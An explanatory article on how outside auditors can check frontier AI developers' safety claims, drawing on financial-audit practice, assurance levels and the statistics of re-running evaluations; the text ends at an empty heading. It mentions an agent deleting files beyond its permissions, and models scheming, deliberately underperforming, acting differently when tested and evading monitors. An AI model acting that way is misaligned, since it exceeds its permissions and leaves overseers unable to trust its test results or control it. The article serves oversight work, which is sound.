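# Ground truth in AI safety audits: what can be checked against independent facts and what rests on judgment

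## What an AI safety audit is, and what ground truth would mean for it

In an AI safety audit, an outside party compares an AI developer's claims about the safety of its models and practices with evidence and stated criteria, and reports the result. Demand for such audits is growing quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six large companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord that sets no date for the auditors to finish. But Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what makes an AI audit rigorous. There is therefore no agreed way to tell whether an auditor who approves a model is right.

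### The parts of an audit

Accountants worked out the structure of an audit before AI audits existed. MyEducator's *Audit Defined* cites the American Accounting Association's definition of an audit as a systematic process of gathering evidence about assertions, determining how closely they match established criteria, and communicating the result to the people who need it. An audit therefore has four parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion.

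Suppose a developer states that before release it tested its new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, as its own policy requires, and that the model scored below the policy's danger threshold. The claim is that the test took place and that the result was below the threshold. The criterion is the standard for judging the claim, which here is the policy and its threshold but in other audits might be a law. The evidence is whatever the auditor uses to compare the claim with the criterion, such as dated test records, the raw scores, or a fresh run of the test. The conclusion is the auditor's answer, and the auditor must be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

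An audit's conclusion is meant for people other than the developer. An Australian standard, APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), defines the purpose of assurance work as raising the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". Those users can easily read too much into a report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favorable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in stricter rules, but the example is still valid.

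The auditee is usually a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best in performance, and "developers" for the companies that train or significantly extend such systems. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Auditors care about checkpoints because a developer can test one and release another, and the two may behave differently.

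Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does, for instance by searching for prompts that get past its safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing them. An auditor can use a framework as a ready-made criterion, but the company being audited wrote it and can change it.

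### Audits, evaluations and developers' own reports

An evaluation measures something, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (their example is a figure for the computing power used in training). An audit needs both. An evaluator can stop after reporting that a model completed 40% of the tasks, but an auditor also has to check whether the developer reported the same number, whether its framework requires any action in response, and whether the developer took that action.

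A developer's own report, typically the "system card" it publishes with a new model, comes from the people who know the model best and have the most to gain from a good result. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that test AI models, observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders who work only from public material don't have this conflict of interest, but they see too little. An audit is meant to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access. Some proposals go as far as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

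What access an auditor needs is in dispute. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. In financial auditing, however, questioning staff is not enough to establish that a control works. This rule comes from *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The two positions are compatible, because staff can direct an auditor to evidence that the auditor must then examine.

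### Three tests for ground truth

Ground truth is a fact that settles a claim and does not depend on the word of either the auditee or the auditor. Auditors rarely hold the fact itself. They hold evidence of it, and that evidence can stand in for the fact when it passes three tests:

1. Origin: the evidence comes from outside the auditee's control, and so does the route by which it reaches the auditor.
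2. Repetition: someone else can obtain the same evidence again.
3. Selection: the auditee did not choose which part of the evidence the auditor sees.

If evidence fails on origin, the auditee may have forged it. If nobody can repeat the work, readers have to trust an auditor who may be careless or keen to keep a paying client. A failure of selection is the easiest to overlook, because every item in a misleading selection can be genuine. A developer could hand over a hundred real transcripts of a model behaving well and withhold the ten in which it behaved badly.

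Financial auditors already work with versions of all three. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained secondhand. Its list of audit procedures includes reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff already performed. The auditor also decides which items to examine, and findings from items chosen for a particular feature, such as their size, do not extend to the rest. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

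Evidence can meet each of these tests to different degrees. The tests cover only whether evidence is trustworthy, so evidence that passes all of them can still have little bearing on the claim.

### An easy case: cash at a bank

If a company reports that it had $50 million at a certain bank on 31 December, the ground truth is in the bank's records. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) describes how an auditor should obtain it. The auditor selects the accounts to confirm, identifies someone at the bank who would know, and writes to that person directly. The request can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which may give more reliable evidence than asking it to confirm a printed figure. The bank must reply directly to the auditor. If it replies to the company instead, the auditor asks the bank to resend the reply to the auditor. A reply from an unexpected address counts as a sign of possible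 tampering.

This does well on all three tests. The bank keeps the record, a second auditor could ask the same bank about the same date, and the auditor chose the account. Selection is still the weakest point, since a letter about one account may not reveal a loan the company never mentioned. The PCAOB therefore wants auditors to consider also asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees.

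Skipping the rules about envelopes and addresses can let a client forge the evidence. The auditor of Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, let Peregrine's staff prepare the confirmation request and say where to send it. She mailed it to a post office box that the chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, secretly controlled, and he returned it with a forged signature from a bank employee, according to the US futures regulator, CFTC (2013). Peregrine's 2011 accounts were wrong by more than $215 million. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* reported that the industry's self-regulatory body, the National Futures Association, also mailed its requests to a box that Wasendorf had set up. The account turned out to hold about $5 million.

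The scheme collapsed in 2012, shortly after the association pressed Wasendorf to accept electronic confirmation, which checks the credentials of whoever replies for the bank. In *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (Bloxham, 2012), Brian Fox, who founded the company that sells the service, said this made Wasendorf realize he would be caught. Fox has a commercial interest in that account, but the sequence of events is consistent with it. He said that confirming all of a company's accounts at one bank cost between $23 and $115.

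Between 2016 and 2018, EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, did not check directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. The bank later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported. When Wirecard filed for insolvency, it disclosed that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist.

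A spreadsheet of test scores that a developer emails to its auditor is the same kind of evidence as those screenshots. The scores may well be correct, but the auditor can't tell from the spreadsheet alone.

### A hard case: "this model poses low risk"

The evidence for a claim like this usually consists of evaluation scores, red-teaming results and descriptions of safeguards. Most of it comes from the developer, who controls the computers that hold the weights and whose staff run many of the tests. No outside institution keeps a record of how dangerous a model is, as a bank does of an account balance. An auditor with access to the right checkpoint and the original settings can partly check the results by running the tests again. It is harder to check whether the developer has left anything out, because the auditor can't ask for tests, checkpoints and incidents that only the developer knows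 about.

An auditor who re-runs every test on the released checkpoint and gets the same scores has confirmed how the model responded to particular inputs, but not that it is "low risk". That claim is a prediction about what a very large number of users, some of them hostile, will manage to do with the model, and how bad the results would be. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, or to foresee how people will use and misuse a system. It also finds little agreement about what the key risks are.

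The word "low" also means nothing without a criterion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, considers a subject fit for this kind of engagement only if practitioners can measure it consistently against criteria and gather enough evidence to support a conclusion. An undefined "low risk" meets neither condition well. Two careful auditors could study the same scores and disagree, and there would be no independent record to show which of them was right.

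Parts of the claim rest on facts an auditor can establish, for example that the developer ran a named test on a given date, on the checkpoint it later released, and recorded a certain score. Getting from those facts to "low" takes judgment.

### How far finance gets

Financial audits have a less solid factual basis than the bank example suggests, though auditors do have some very good sources of fact. Banks can confirm cash balances. Auditors can count inventory themselves or watch the company's staff count it, although the PCAOB notes that watching covers only that moment and that people may work differently when observed. Later events also settle many claims. If a company says in December that a customer owes it $1 million, and the customer pays $1 million in February, the auditor can match the payment to the invoice.

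Auditors can't fully check valuation this way. The PCAOB treats the claim that an asset exists as separate from the claim that the company has recorded it at an appropriate amount. A count can establish that there are 10,000 phones in a warehouse, but their value depends on a forecast of whether anyone will buy them at the expected price. When the PCAOB changed its rules on the use of specialists, it observed that estimates of this sort had become more common and more significant in company accounts. Even where the facts are good, somebody has to decide when the evidence is enough. An older US standard, the PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980), states that the measure of the evidence's validity "lies in the judgment of the auditor."

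AI safety audits seem to have the same mixture of fact and judgment, but with much less that can be checked against independent facts. The nearest equivalent to the customer's later payment is what happens after release. A serious incident can refute a claim of low risk, but a year without reported incidents supports the claim only weakly, because the developer may have missed incidents or kept them to itself, and because rare disasters may take a while to happen even when the safeguards are bad.

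### Ritualization

When facts are scarce, an audit can become ritualized, meaning that it keeps its forms but loses its power to find or change anything. Peregrine's auditor had a request, a signed reply and a bank balance on file, but the file was worthless. Brundage and colleagues list the danger that AI auditing will turn into a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems for the field. The danger is probably greatest for claims like "low risk", because an empty opinion about a model's risk can stand for years, whereas a call to the bank is enough to expose one about a bank balance.

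Anyone who carries out an AI safety audit, pays for one or has to decide whether to believe one therefore needs to know which of the developer's claims an auditor can check against facts, and what keeps the auditor honest about the rest.

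## Breaking a safety claim into parts that can be checked

A developer's safety claim usually packs several facts and at least one judgment into a single sentence, so the auditor's first task is to take it apart. The auditor copies out the claim in the developer's own words and lists everything that must be true for it to hold, one statement to a line. Each line then gets one of four marks:

- Re-performance: the auditor can do the work again and compare the results, for example by re-running a test.
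- Outside record: somebody other than the developer holds a record that settles the matter, such as a dated copy of a policy in a web archive.
- Inside only: the evidence exists, but only in the developer's systems or in the memories of its staff.
- Judgment: no record would settle the matter, even if the auditor could see everything.

A line that seems to need two marks is usually two statements, and the auditor should split it again.

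Safety claims are often narrower than they sound. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. An auditor can check the scores. Whether the model is safer in the ordinary sense depends on how good those evaluations are, which the audit should list separately.

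Many lines end up marked "inside only". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Other lines concern the company more than the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally, whereas most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces. An auditor with enough access can still check these lines, but must also consider how easily the developer could have altered the evidence.

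### Assertions borrowed from financial auditing

An auditor can easily leave something off the list. Financial auditors reduce that risk with a standard set of "assertions", the kinds of claim that a company implicitly makes about every figure in its accounts. The PCAOB names five: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Other auditing standards list accuracy and cut-off separately. The PCAOB lets auditors use a different set if it is good enough to identify the ways the accounts could be wrong, and an AI auditor can do the same.

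Existence means that what the report describes is real. For example, the developer did run the hacking test, and the safeguard in the system card does operate. Completeness means that the report leaves out nothing relevant, such as a bad test run, an unreleased model or an incident. Accuracy means that the details are correct. If the reported score is 40%, the model completed 40% of the tasks, with the tools and the number of attempts that the developer describes.

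Cut-off is about dates. A real sale on 2 January doesn't belong in December's revenue. For AI, the important dates are those of the test, the last change to the model and the release. If the developer kept training the model after testing it, the test result is real and accurate but applies to an earlier version of the model.

Valuation concerns whether the company has attached the right value or importance to something, such as the price unsold phones will fetch in accounts, or whether completing 40% of the hacking tasks amounts to a low or high risk in AI. Presentation is also worth keeping from the PCAOB's list, because a correct score can mislead if the system card pairs it with a badly chosen comparison. Rights and obligations, which covers matters such as who owns an asset, seems less useful here.

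### Why "there were no other incidents" is hard to check

Suppose a developer discloses that in March one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) deleted files it had no permission to touch. To check this, the auditor can read the session transcript, look at the server's records and talk to the owner of the files, and one good record is enough to confirm it. But if the developer adds that there were no other incidents that year, the auditor could read a thousand genuine records and still accept a false claim because the record of another incident was missing.

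To test existence, an auditor starts from the developer's report and traces each item back to evidence. To test completeness, the auditor must start from a list that the developer did not draw up for the report and check whether the report includes everything relevant on it. The PCAOB treats this as a question of relevance, which depends partly on whether the auditor designed the procedure to catch overstatement or understatement. Developers have little reason to exaggerate their incidents, and examining the ones they disclosed is a good way to find exaggeration but not omissions.

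A small random sample will probably miss rare incidents. Suppose the developer's agents ran 10 million sessions in the year and ten of them contained a serious incident. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 0.1% chance of including any of the ten. For an even chance, the auditor would need to read around 670,000 sessions. In practice the auditor has to use software to search the sessions, and then needs to know whether the software would detect an incident. The developer may also not have logged every session.

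Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards against omission. Auditors can compare a company's private documents with its public ones, sample its logs at random, and look for undisclosed AI systems by tracking how the company used its computing power, a method called compute accounting. Employees can report omissions through protected channels, perhaps for a reward. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already provide. Most of these measures give the auditor a starting point outside the developer's report, but none can prove that nothing is missing. So the auditor would do better to sign a narrower statement, such as "we searched these logs for these kinds of incident, by this method, and found no others."

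### Which evidence to prefer

An auditor can often check the same line in several ways. Besides preferring independent sources and evidence that the auditor obtains directly, the PCAOB ranks original documents above copies or conversions. It also gives more weight to a company's own records when the company has effective controls over them, such as a system that stops staff from changing entries later. When an outside party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the auditor has to consider how much they weaken it.

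The PCAOB states these as general comparisons and does not combine them into one scale. Applied to an AI developer, they suggest roughly this order, from strongest to weakest:

1. results that the auditor produces, such as a fresh test run on a model whose identity the auditor has checked
2. records that an outside party sends straight to the auditor, such as a cloud provider's usage figures
3. outside records that reach the auditor through the developer
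4. the developer's original logs, from systems whose controls the auditor has tested
5. summaries, spreadsheets and slides that the developer's staff prepared
6. what staff say in interviews

Auditors can easily put too much trust in outside records that arrive through the company, as Wirecard's auditor did with screenshots. When such information is electronic, a newer PCAOB rule requires the auditor to find out where it came from and how the company received and stored it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that would prevent modification. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, has also proposed stronger requirements for evaluating the relevance and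 reliability of evidence (IAASB, 2026).

Like the three tests for ground truth, the ranking covers reliability but not relevance. A high rank also doesn't settle a conflict between sources. If staff describe an incident that isn't in the logs, the auditor can't simply prefer the logs, because the PCAOB requires further work to resolve the inconsistency.

### A worked example

Take the claim "the model is below our threshold for cyber risk and our safeguards are adequate", and suppose that the model has been on sale for some months. An auditor might break it down like this:

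| What must be true | Assertion | Mark | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The threshold is the one in the developer's published framework | Presentation | Outside record | Dated copies of the framework in public archives |
| 2. The developer ran the tests that the framework requires | Existence | Inside only | Original logs of the test runs |
| 3. The reported scores are correct | Accuracy | Re-performance | A fresh run on the same checkpoint with the same settings |
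| 4. The developer reported every run, including the bad ones | Completeness | Inside only | A full list of jobs from the testing computers, compared with the report |
| 5. The model did not change between the tests and the release | Cut-off | Inside only | Training records and the dates of checkpoints |
| 6. The testers drew out the model's full ability | Valuation | Judgment | The testers' methods, and the auditor's own attempt at a higher score |
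| 7. A model that fails these tests can't give much help with a serious attack | Valuation | Judgment | The developer's reasoning, and the views of security experts |
| 8. The safeguards are running in the public product | Existence | Re-performance | Forbidden requests from ordinary customer accounts |
| 9. The safeguards block as many attacks as the developer reports | Accuracy | Re-performance | The same attacks, run again |
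| 10. Outsiders know of no serious misuse that the developer left out | Completeness | Outside record | Reports from victims, security companies and police |
| 11. The remaining risk is small enough to accept | Valuation | Judgment | The developer's definition of "adequate", if it has one |

Eight of the eleven lines concern facts, and the other three are judgments that connect those facts to the words "cyber risk" and "adequate". The claim fails if any one line fails, so an auditor who confirms all eight factual lines can't count the claim as eight-elevenths confirmed.

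Evidence still matters for the judgment lines, mostly because it can refute them. If the auditor gets a much higher score from the model than the developer did, line 6 is false. If the auditor gets the same score, line 6 may be true, or both teams may have missed the same technique.

It makes sense to start with quick checks that could overturn the claim. Comparing the threshold with the one in an archived copy of the framework might take an afternoon. If the developer raised the threshold a week before release without announcing it, the auditor should tell readers, whatever else the audit finds.

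### The assumptions behind the tests

Lines 6 and 7 would be missing from many developers' accounts of their testing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that safety arguments built on evaluations depend on assumptions that developers may not have examined properly, and that developers should have to state and justify them. Evaluators typically think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't do them, the evaluators infer that it is safe to release.

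That inference requires at least three things. First, the evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Second, failure at the proxy task must mean failure at the real one, so that no other path leads to the same damage. For example, a model that cannot break into a practice network might still help criminals a great deal by writing convincing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. Third, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

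Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing a model, though this is harder if those people work for a well-resourced state. Evaluators can have advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't get dangerous help from the model, ordinary users probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions when the danger is a model acting on its own. Such a model might find routes to harm that no human considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

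Claims about future models depend on further assumptions. A developer may plan to stop when a model shows early warning signs, but this works only if the signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict how far ahead the signs will appear, or whether they will come first at all.

They propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, that outside experts review them, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be well justified today, so applying this rule strictly could halt a lot of current work. An auditor can use the list of assumptions without adopting the stopping rule. The list turns lines 6 and 7 into written statements that experts can challenge, although they will still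 need judgment to decide what counts as adequate. The auditor should probably draft a list before reading the developer's, because the developer's will omit any assumptions it hasn't noticed.

### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, bases its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on the same idea of breaking claims down. Embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and draws on auditing practice in other industries.

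The subject is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo holds that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

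1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Almost all the evidence about training is inside the company. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) sorts it into checkpoints from the middle of training, the training data (including the practice tasks and their rewards), and a record of the decisions staff made along the way. Testing the finished model may not be enough, because a model would pass if it hid its aims competently and outsiders could not follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might have hidden its aims less well. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely.

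The record of decisions matters because a series of reasonable steps can add up to a bad result. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples with nicer reasoning. Apollo Research argues that doing this often enough becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning presentable. An auditor could count how often it happened but would have no criterion for judging the result, because Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

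Checking the claim about evaluations is the closest to ordinary re-performance, because an outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests and design new ones. Whether the testing is "strong" is a judgment. Test results can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this evaluation awareness as one reason not to rely only on tests of the final checkpoint.

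"Never attempted" is a completeness claim, which makes it hard to check. The evidence would come from logs of the company's internal use of its models and from monitors, which are systems, often AI models, that watch other models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) splits the monitoring question into six smaller claims. One is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. An auditor can check this by comparing a list of those settings with a list of the monitored ones, provided the first list is complete. Two others are that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company and that the monitors are trustworthy.

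The fourth claim is about what would happen, so past records alone can't settle it. An auditor can stage examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the developer catches, though real attempts may look different from staged ones. The catch rate also determines how much weight the third claim deserves. A year without an alarm is fairly good evidence that the model attempted little or nothing if the monitors catch nine staged attempts in ten, but weak evidence if they catch one in ten.

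Apollo plans to carry out assessments like these, so it has an interest in developers accepting the need for them. It concedes that it isn't clear how to test for such a schemer, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one outside experiments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first trial, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four areas that match the four claims.

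### What each level of assurance takes on trust

Access and time limit how many parts of a safety claim an auditor can check, and readers have to take the rest on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much is still taken on trust.

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, by the authors' very uncertain estimate. The auditors test the model through an interface like the one customers' software uses, read some documents and interview key staff. They largely accept what the developer tells them, so they would miss a hidden training run or a written policy that staff ignore. In the worked example, they could settle most of the re-performance lines but would have to accept the developer's word for most of the inside-only ones.

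At AAL-2 the auditors spend months reviewing the company's records, repeat a sample of its evaluations and examine how staff made decisions. An audit at this level costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at both levels to be better at finding honest errors than fraud.

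AAL-3 involves several years of continuous oversight, full access to all models and the authority to examine anything. The auditors could detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. They still assume that their monitoring tools work as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. At AAL-4 they drop those assumptions by using hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several teams that share no dependencies. The remaining risks are an evasion method that no expert has thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

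More access mainly makes auditors less likely to be deceived or to overlook something. It helps much less with the lines that rest on judgment, since auditors with full access can still disagree about whether a practice network is a good stand-in for a real one. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques if nobody in the industry knows about them.

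In January 2026 they described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Part of the problem is technical. Both levels need reliable compute accounting, which is hard, and cryptographic records of how a company trained each model. AAL-4 also requires logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Auditors also need testing environments that keep the company from watching the tests and the auditors from leaking the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

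The organizational obstacles may be just as serious. AAL-3 requires funding from outside the audited company and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports, and AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. The authors thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Access has widened since then. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For many inside-only lines, this kind of access lets evaluators check the company's records instead of relying on its word. The records still come from systems that the company runs, so evaluators also need a way to check whether those systems recorded everything.

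## Re-running the developer's evaluations

Re-running an evaluation is the best check on a reported score, and a much stronger one than reading about the test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed this and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who only read a report can find flaws in its argument but can't tell whether its numbers are right.

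Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that independent replication depends on access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it. They also report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is probably too little time to repeat a developer's tests, fix whatever breaks and investigate any differences in the results.

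### Confirming the model's identity

Before running anything, the auditor has to confirm that the model under test is the one customers get. This is fairly easy with access to the files. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash. The auditor hashes the tested checkpoint and the weights on the servers that answer customers, then checks that the two hashes match. The auditor should compute both hashes or watch the computation, rather than accept hashes the developer sends.

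The hashes can differ even if nobody retrained the model, because developers often save money by serving a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to fewer digits. Rounding can change behavior, so the auditor should run at least part of the evaluation on the compressed copy. Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same. The developer may still have added hidden instructions or filters to one version and not the other.

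An auditor who can reach the public model only through its interface has to compare answers instead. Suppose the auditor asks the tested checkpoint and the public model to name a city at random, 500 times each, and the checkpoint picks Paris 30% of the time and the public model 40%. If the two were identical, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tries, so something differs between them. In practice the auditor would use many prompts and send them from ordinary customer accounts so the developer can't route them to a special copy.

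This method is much better at finding a difference than at ruling one out. If the developer's retraining changed only how the model handles rare requests, its answers about cities will look the same. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes identifying a model from its output alone as unreliable and proposes cryptographic proofs instead.

### Fixing the settings

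A modern evaluation tests a model together with its "harness", the software that gives an agent prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what a report should specify, as far as security allows: the model and its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools, the safeguards, the scoring, and the budget of time, attempts and tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). OpenAI wrote the list for outsiders testing its own products, but an auditor can also use it to demand the settings from a developer. If the developer can't supply them, nobody can repeat its test, and the auditor should report that.

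Regrading the developer's saved transcripts is the first step that takes the least work. If the grader is an ordinary program, the new score should exactly match the original. Any difference is then due to a mistake or a change in the files, and the auditor doesn't need statistics to establish this.

The auditor should run the test twice. The first run copies the developer's settings as closely as possible, to check whether the reported score is accurate. The second uses whatever settings the auditor thinks will produce the model's best performance. An auditor who skips the first run and gets a higher score with better prompts won't know whether the developer misreported its result or just used worse prompts.

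Auditors also need to check for missing tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many AI evaluations, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding test called SWE-bench Verified, because of trouble with the computing setup. If a model solved 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%. That range hardly matters for a coding leaderboard, but if a safety threshold were set at 70%, the missing problems could determine whether the model reached it.

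### Why identical runs differ

Even with every setting fixed, two runs will rarely give the same score. Language models usually choose each token at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but its answers often still differ between runs. This is because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer.

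Evaluations of agents are even harder to reproduce, because one different command early on can lead the agent to take a different route through the task. The content of a website the agent uses may also have changed since the developer's run, or a slow server may cause a failure unrelated to the model.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was above 1.5 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so two honest teams could report scores 4 points apart.

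The computing setup alone can also change an agent's score by more than the gap between leading models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran one coding test on six setups with different amounts of computing resources, and the score was 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least, according to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes, but those beyond about three times the specified amount helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. An auditor who rents smaller machines than the developer used may therefore get a lower score on an evaluation of dangerous abilities and wrongly conclude that the developer was being cautious.

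### Telling noise from disagreement

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave dangerous help in 3% of 1,000 trials, and the auditor's re-run finds 5% of 1,000. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically pushes such a gap, is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points.

The gap of 2 points is about 2.3 standard errors. If the model's true failure rate was the same in both runs, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is below the conventional 5% threshold. The auditor therefore has good reason to investigate, but no proof of wrongdoing. The data are compatible with a true gap of between 0.3 and 3.7 points.

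This calculation treats the 1,000 trials as independent. Many evaluations instead use, say, 100 prompts with ten attempts at each, and attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the auditor wrote 100 new prompts of the same kind, and the correlation between attempts at one prompt was 0.5, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the 2-point gap could easily arise by chance. If the auditor reused the developer's exact prompts, differences in difficulty would cancel out, and the simple formula would overstate the noise.

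An auditor who repeats many evaluations will find some large gaps by chance. Out of 40 honest results, about two should differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The direction of the gaps can be more informative than their size. By chance alone, the auditor's result would be worse than the developer's about half the time, so the probability of ten separate evaluations all coming out worse is about 1 in 1,000. If that happens, the auditor should look for a systematic cause, which might be a difference in setup or the developer publishing its best runs. If a model's true failure rate is 4%, a developer that runs 1,000 trials five times and publishes the lowest figure will typically report about 3.3%.

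Small re-runs often miss real differences. If the true rates are 3% and 5%, two runs of 1,000 trials each will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only about 63% of the time. With 100 trials each, the auditor would nearly always have to report that the results were consistent, which would be weak evidence that the true rates match. It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and choose the number of trials needed to detect it. The gap between 3% and 5% could change the conclusion if the developer's policy sets the limit at 4%, but if the limit is 20%, the auditor can probably just note the gap.

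Evaluations of rare failures often find none. If no failures occur in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a common shortcut called the rule of three. It works because a model with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If customers made a million similar requests a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean trials. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

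### Faults that a re-run reproduces

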